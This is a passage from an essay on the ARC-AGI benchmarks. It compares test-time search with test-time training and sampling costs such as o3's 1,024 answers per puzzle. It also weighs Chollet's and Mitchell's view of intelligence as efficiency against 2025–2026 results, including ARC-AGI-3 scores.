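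The published token counts fit the simpler account. OpenAI had o3 answer each puzzle 6 times at the lower setting and 1,024 times at the higher one. Dividing the total tokens by those numbers gives about 55,000 tokens per answer at both settings, a plausible length for a single chain of thought. Repeated sampling therefore accounts for the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle that Chollet took as a sign that o3 was exploring an enormous number of paths. The figures do not rule out branching within each answer, but they provide no evidence of it.

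ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) distinguishes reasoning from search. R1-Zero and R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 14% and 15.8%, and OpenAI's o1 scored between 20.5% and 35%. A table in the analysis labels all three "no search" and describes only the early o3 as using search and sampling. A single chain of thought, however long, therefore did not count as search. A year later, *ARC Prize 2025* was broader, citing models' self-correction within a chain as evidence of iterative refinement.

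R1-Zero also removed one of Chollet's reservations about o3. He thought that o3, unlike the program search he favoured, depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, using only reinforcement learning, and it scored almost as well as R1, which had them. ARC Prize concluded that models could learn to reason without human examples where answers are easy to verify, but still needed them to reason across a wider range of subjects. Chollet's other reservation was that o3's plain-language programs can't be executed directly, so another model has to judge them and may go wrong on unfamiliar problems.

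His other reservation applies less to systems that write code while they reason. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, Qwen3.8-27B could check its programs directly on the demonstration pairs. It also ran on contest hardware, so a provider's hidden search system cannot explain its results.

Whether this counts as search is partly a matter of definition, but its origin matters for Chollet's argument. In June 2024 Patel described the optimists' view that reinforcement learning would add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years. Chollet thought adding such reasoning was the hard part and would need a different architecture. The optimists were closer to right about how reasoning would arrive. Chollet's view that direct answers were not enough also held up, since the gains came with far more computation at test time.

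### Programs and weights as refinement loops

The search and training routes look less separate in *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, which defines a refinement loop as a process that uses feedback to repeatedly turn one program or model into a slightly better one. Evolutionary search refines code or plain-language instructions this way, and TTT refines a network's weights. Chollet made a similar point to Patel in 2024, calling the two routes opposite ends of one spectrum, with deep recombination of a few building blocks at one end and shallow recombination of very many at the other.

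Some systems fall between search and training. *ARC Prize 2024* describes a method by Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane that adjusts an internal vector representing the puzzle's rule, rather than the model's weights. It uses both random search and gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that normally trains a network. CompressARC is also a mixed case because it uses gradient descent for a job usually done by program search.

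Test-time search and test-time training are both refinement loops, but that category is very broad. Pretraining and biological evolution also make step-by-step improvements using feedback. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that "refinement is intelligence", but this leaves out the efficiency that Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, since a process can be a refinement loop whether it needs ten steps or a billion.

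The two routes differ in practice even if they belong to one family. A person can read a Python program and run it on the demonstration pairs. A chain of thought is also readable, but checking it takes more judgement. A weight update is a large set of numbers with no obvious meaning. A team can still test an updated model by holding back a demonstration pair, but the median ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has only three, which would leave two for training.

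Systems on either route can keep what they learn, though most ARC entries don't. A typical TTT system discards its adapter after each puzzle. A program search also starts afresh unless its software saves useful code, as Eric Pang's evolutionary system does by building a library of reusable pieces. SOAR goes further and trains the model on programs from its own search. ARC Prize expected commercial developers to do something similar by training new models on reasoning that has passed a check, which would build the results of search into the new models' weights.

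The two routes also need different feedback. A program search can use any test that accepts or rejects a candidate. The usual form of TTT needs correct outputs, because training uses the error in each prediction to calculate how to change every weight. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a system could collect its own examples by recording what each move does. TTT-Discover learns from scores instead of correct outputs, but the scores must show how good a candidate is, not just whether it passes.

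Search and TTT also differ in how their compute needs grow. Each extra step in a program multiplies the number of possibilities, so an unguided search soon requires too much compute. TTT's compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of updates, however complicated the hidden rule is. But Chollet argues that gradient descent needs many examples and generalises only to cases close to them.

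### The price of a high score

If accuracy keeps rising with the number of attempts, a high score may reflect a large budget more than an intelligent method. *ARC Prize 2024* estimated that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% by generating, testing and debugging about 100 million programs per puzzle. For 100 puzzles, that is ten billion programs, at an estimated cost of several million dollars.

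The report doesn't include a derivation of the estimate, but Greenblatt's published figures lead to almost the same number. His best prompt would solve about 37% of puzzles with 4,096 programs, and each doubling added about three percentage points. Debugging then fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures. Reaching 85% after debugging requires solving about 81% before it, because fixing a fifth of the other 19% adds nearly four points. Going from 37% to 81% takes almost 15 doublings, or about 110 million programs. Greenblatt called the assumption about debugging dubious at this scale, and a straight-line trend in accuracy can't continue past 100%, so the estimate is a rough guide at best.

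ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, objected to such scores in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It treats intelligence as how efficiently a system converts information into action across many situations. By this measure, a system that needs 100 guesses to find the answer has done poorly, though it may look intelligent once it succeeds. People seem to consider and check only a handful of possibilities. Because more computation can always raise a search system's score, ARC Prize now reports cost alongside accuracy.

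The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. A strong human chess player examines far fewer moves than a computer because the player understands the type of position on the board. By analogy, a system better at abstraction should need less search. Mitchell doubted that Greenblatt's method involved any abstraction, and raised the same question about MindsAI's test-time training, whose gains seemed to come largely from more computation.

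This objection depends on which resource one counts. Chollet told Patel that program search is extremely efficient with data, since it can find a general rule from one or two examples, but very inefficient with computation. If intelligence means learning a lot from little data, brute-force search does well. To rule it out, the definition must also count computation, and it then needs an exchange rate between the two. ARC Prize uses dollars per puzzle, which is practical but would make the same system look more intelligent whenever chips became cheaper.

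The early o3 passed 85% at about the time of the estimate, with 1,024 answers per puzzle instead of 100 million programs. Each answer was long, and the run cost about $4,560 per puzzle at the price ARC Prize later assigned. But the model scored 75.7% with only six answers per puzzle, which cost $26 per puzzle. Going from 6 to 1,024 answers added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling. Most of the advance over GPT-4o therefore came from better individual answers, the kind of improvement Chollet and Mitchell had asked for.

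### Knowledge coverage and the results of 2026

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his co-authors weakened the claim that models only retrieve. They wrote that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems, as opposed to applying stored knowledge and skills) and can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know. But these models work reliably only where their training covers the subject well and the task gives feedback that a system can check. In their view, human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. They expected further progress towards AGI to need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

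The contrast between people and models is less clear than it sounds, because people bring knowledge to the test too. In 2024 Chollet himself said that reasoning needs building blocks from memory. When Patel suggested that arcade games teach people some of the patterns in ARC puzzles, Chollet counted this as core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, space and number that children acquire by about the age of four. The comparison should therefore be about how far people and models can go beyond what they already know.

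ARC-AGI-3 was a natural test because players have to work out each game for themselves. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge, under both harnesses. So most of the points it missed under the Standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning between moves, not from gaps in its training.

Knowledge may still explain much of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed far behind GPT-6 even with its reasoning preserved, so GPT-6 had some further advantage. It could be better reasoning, more practice on similar games, or both, and the scores alone don't show which. To test the coverage claim fairly, researchers would need to measure how well a model knows a subject before predicting which new tasks it will fail. Otherwise, coverage can explain any result after the fact.

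The results are harder to reconcile with the same report's description of ARC-AGI-3's action-based scoring as a formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. On that measure, the best models now roughly match people playing a game for the first time, though the measure excludes the computation used to choose each move.

The report predicted that engineering would close the accuracy gap on the older grid puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science. Within a year, four offline entries had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 using about 42 cents of computing per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle on the easier first version. Neither figure includes earlier learning, whether that is the models' prior training or a person's upbringing and education.

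Chollet has also proposed a practical sign that AGI has arrived, which is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Near-perfect scores on three existing benchmarks do not meet this condition, which also covers tasks that nobody has designed yet.
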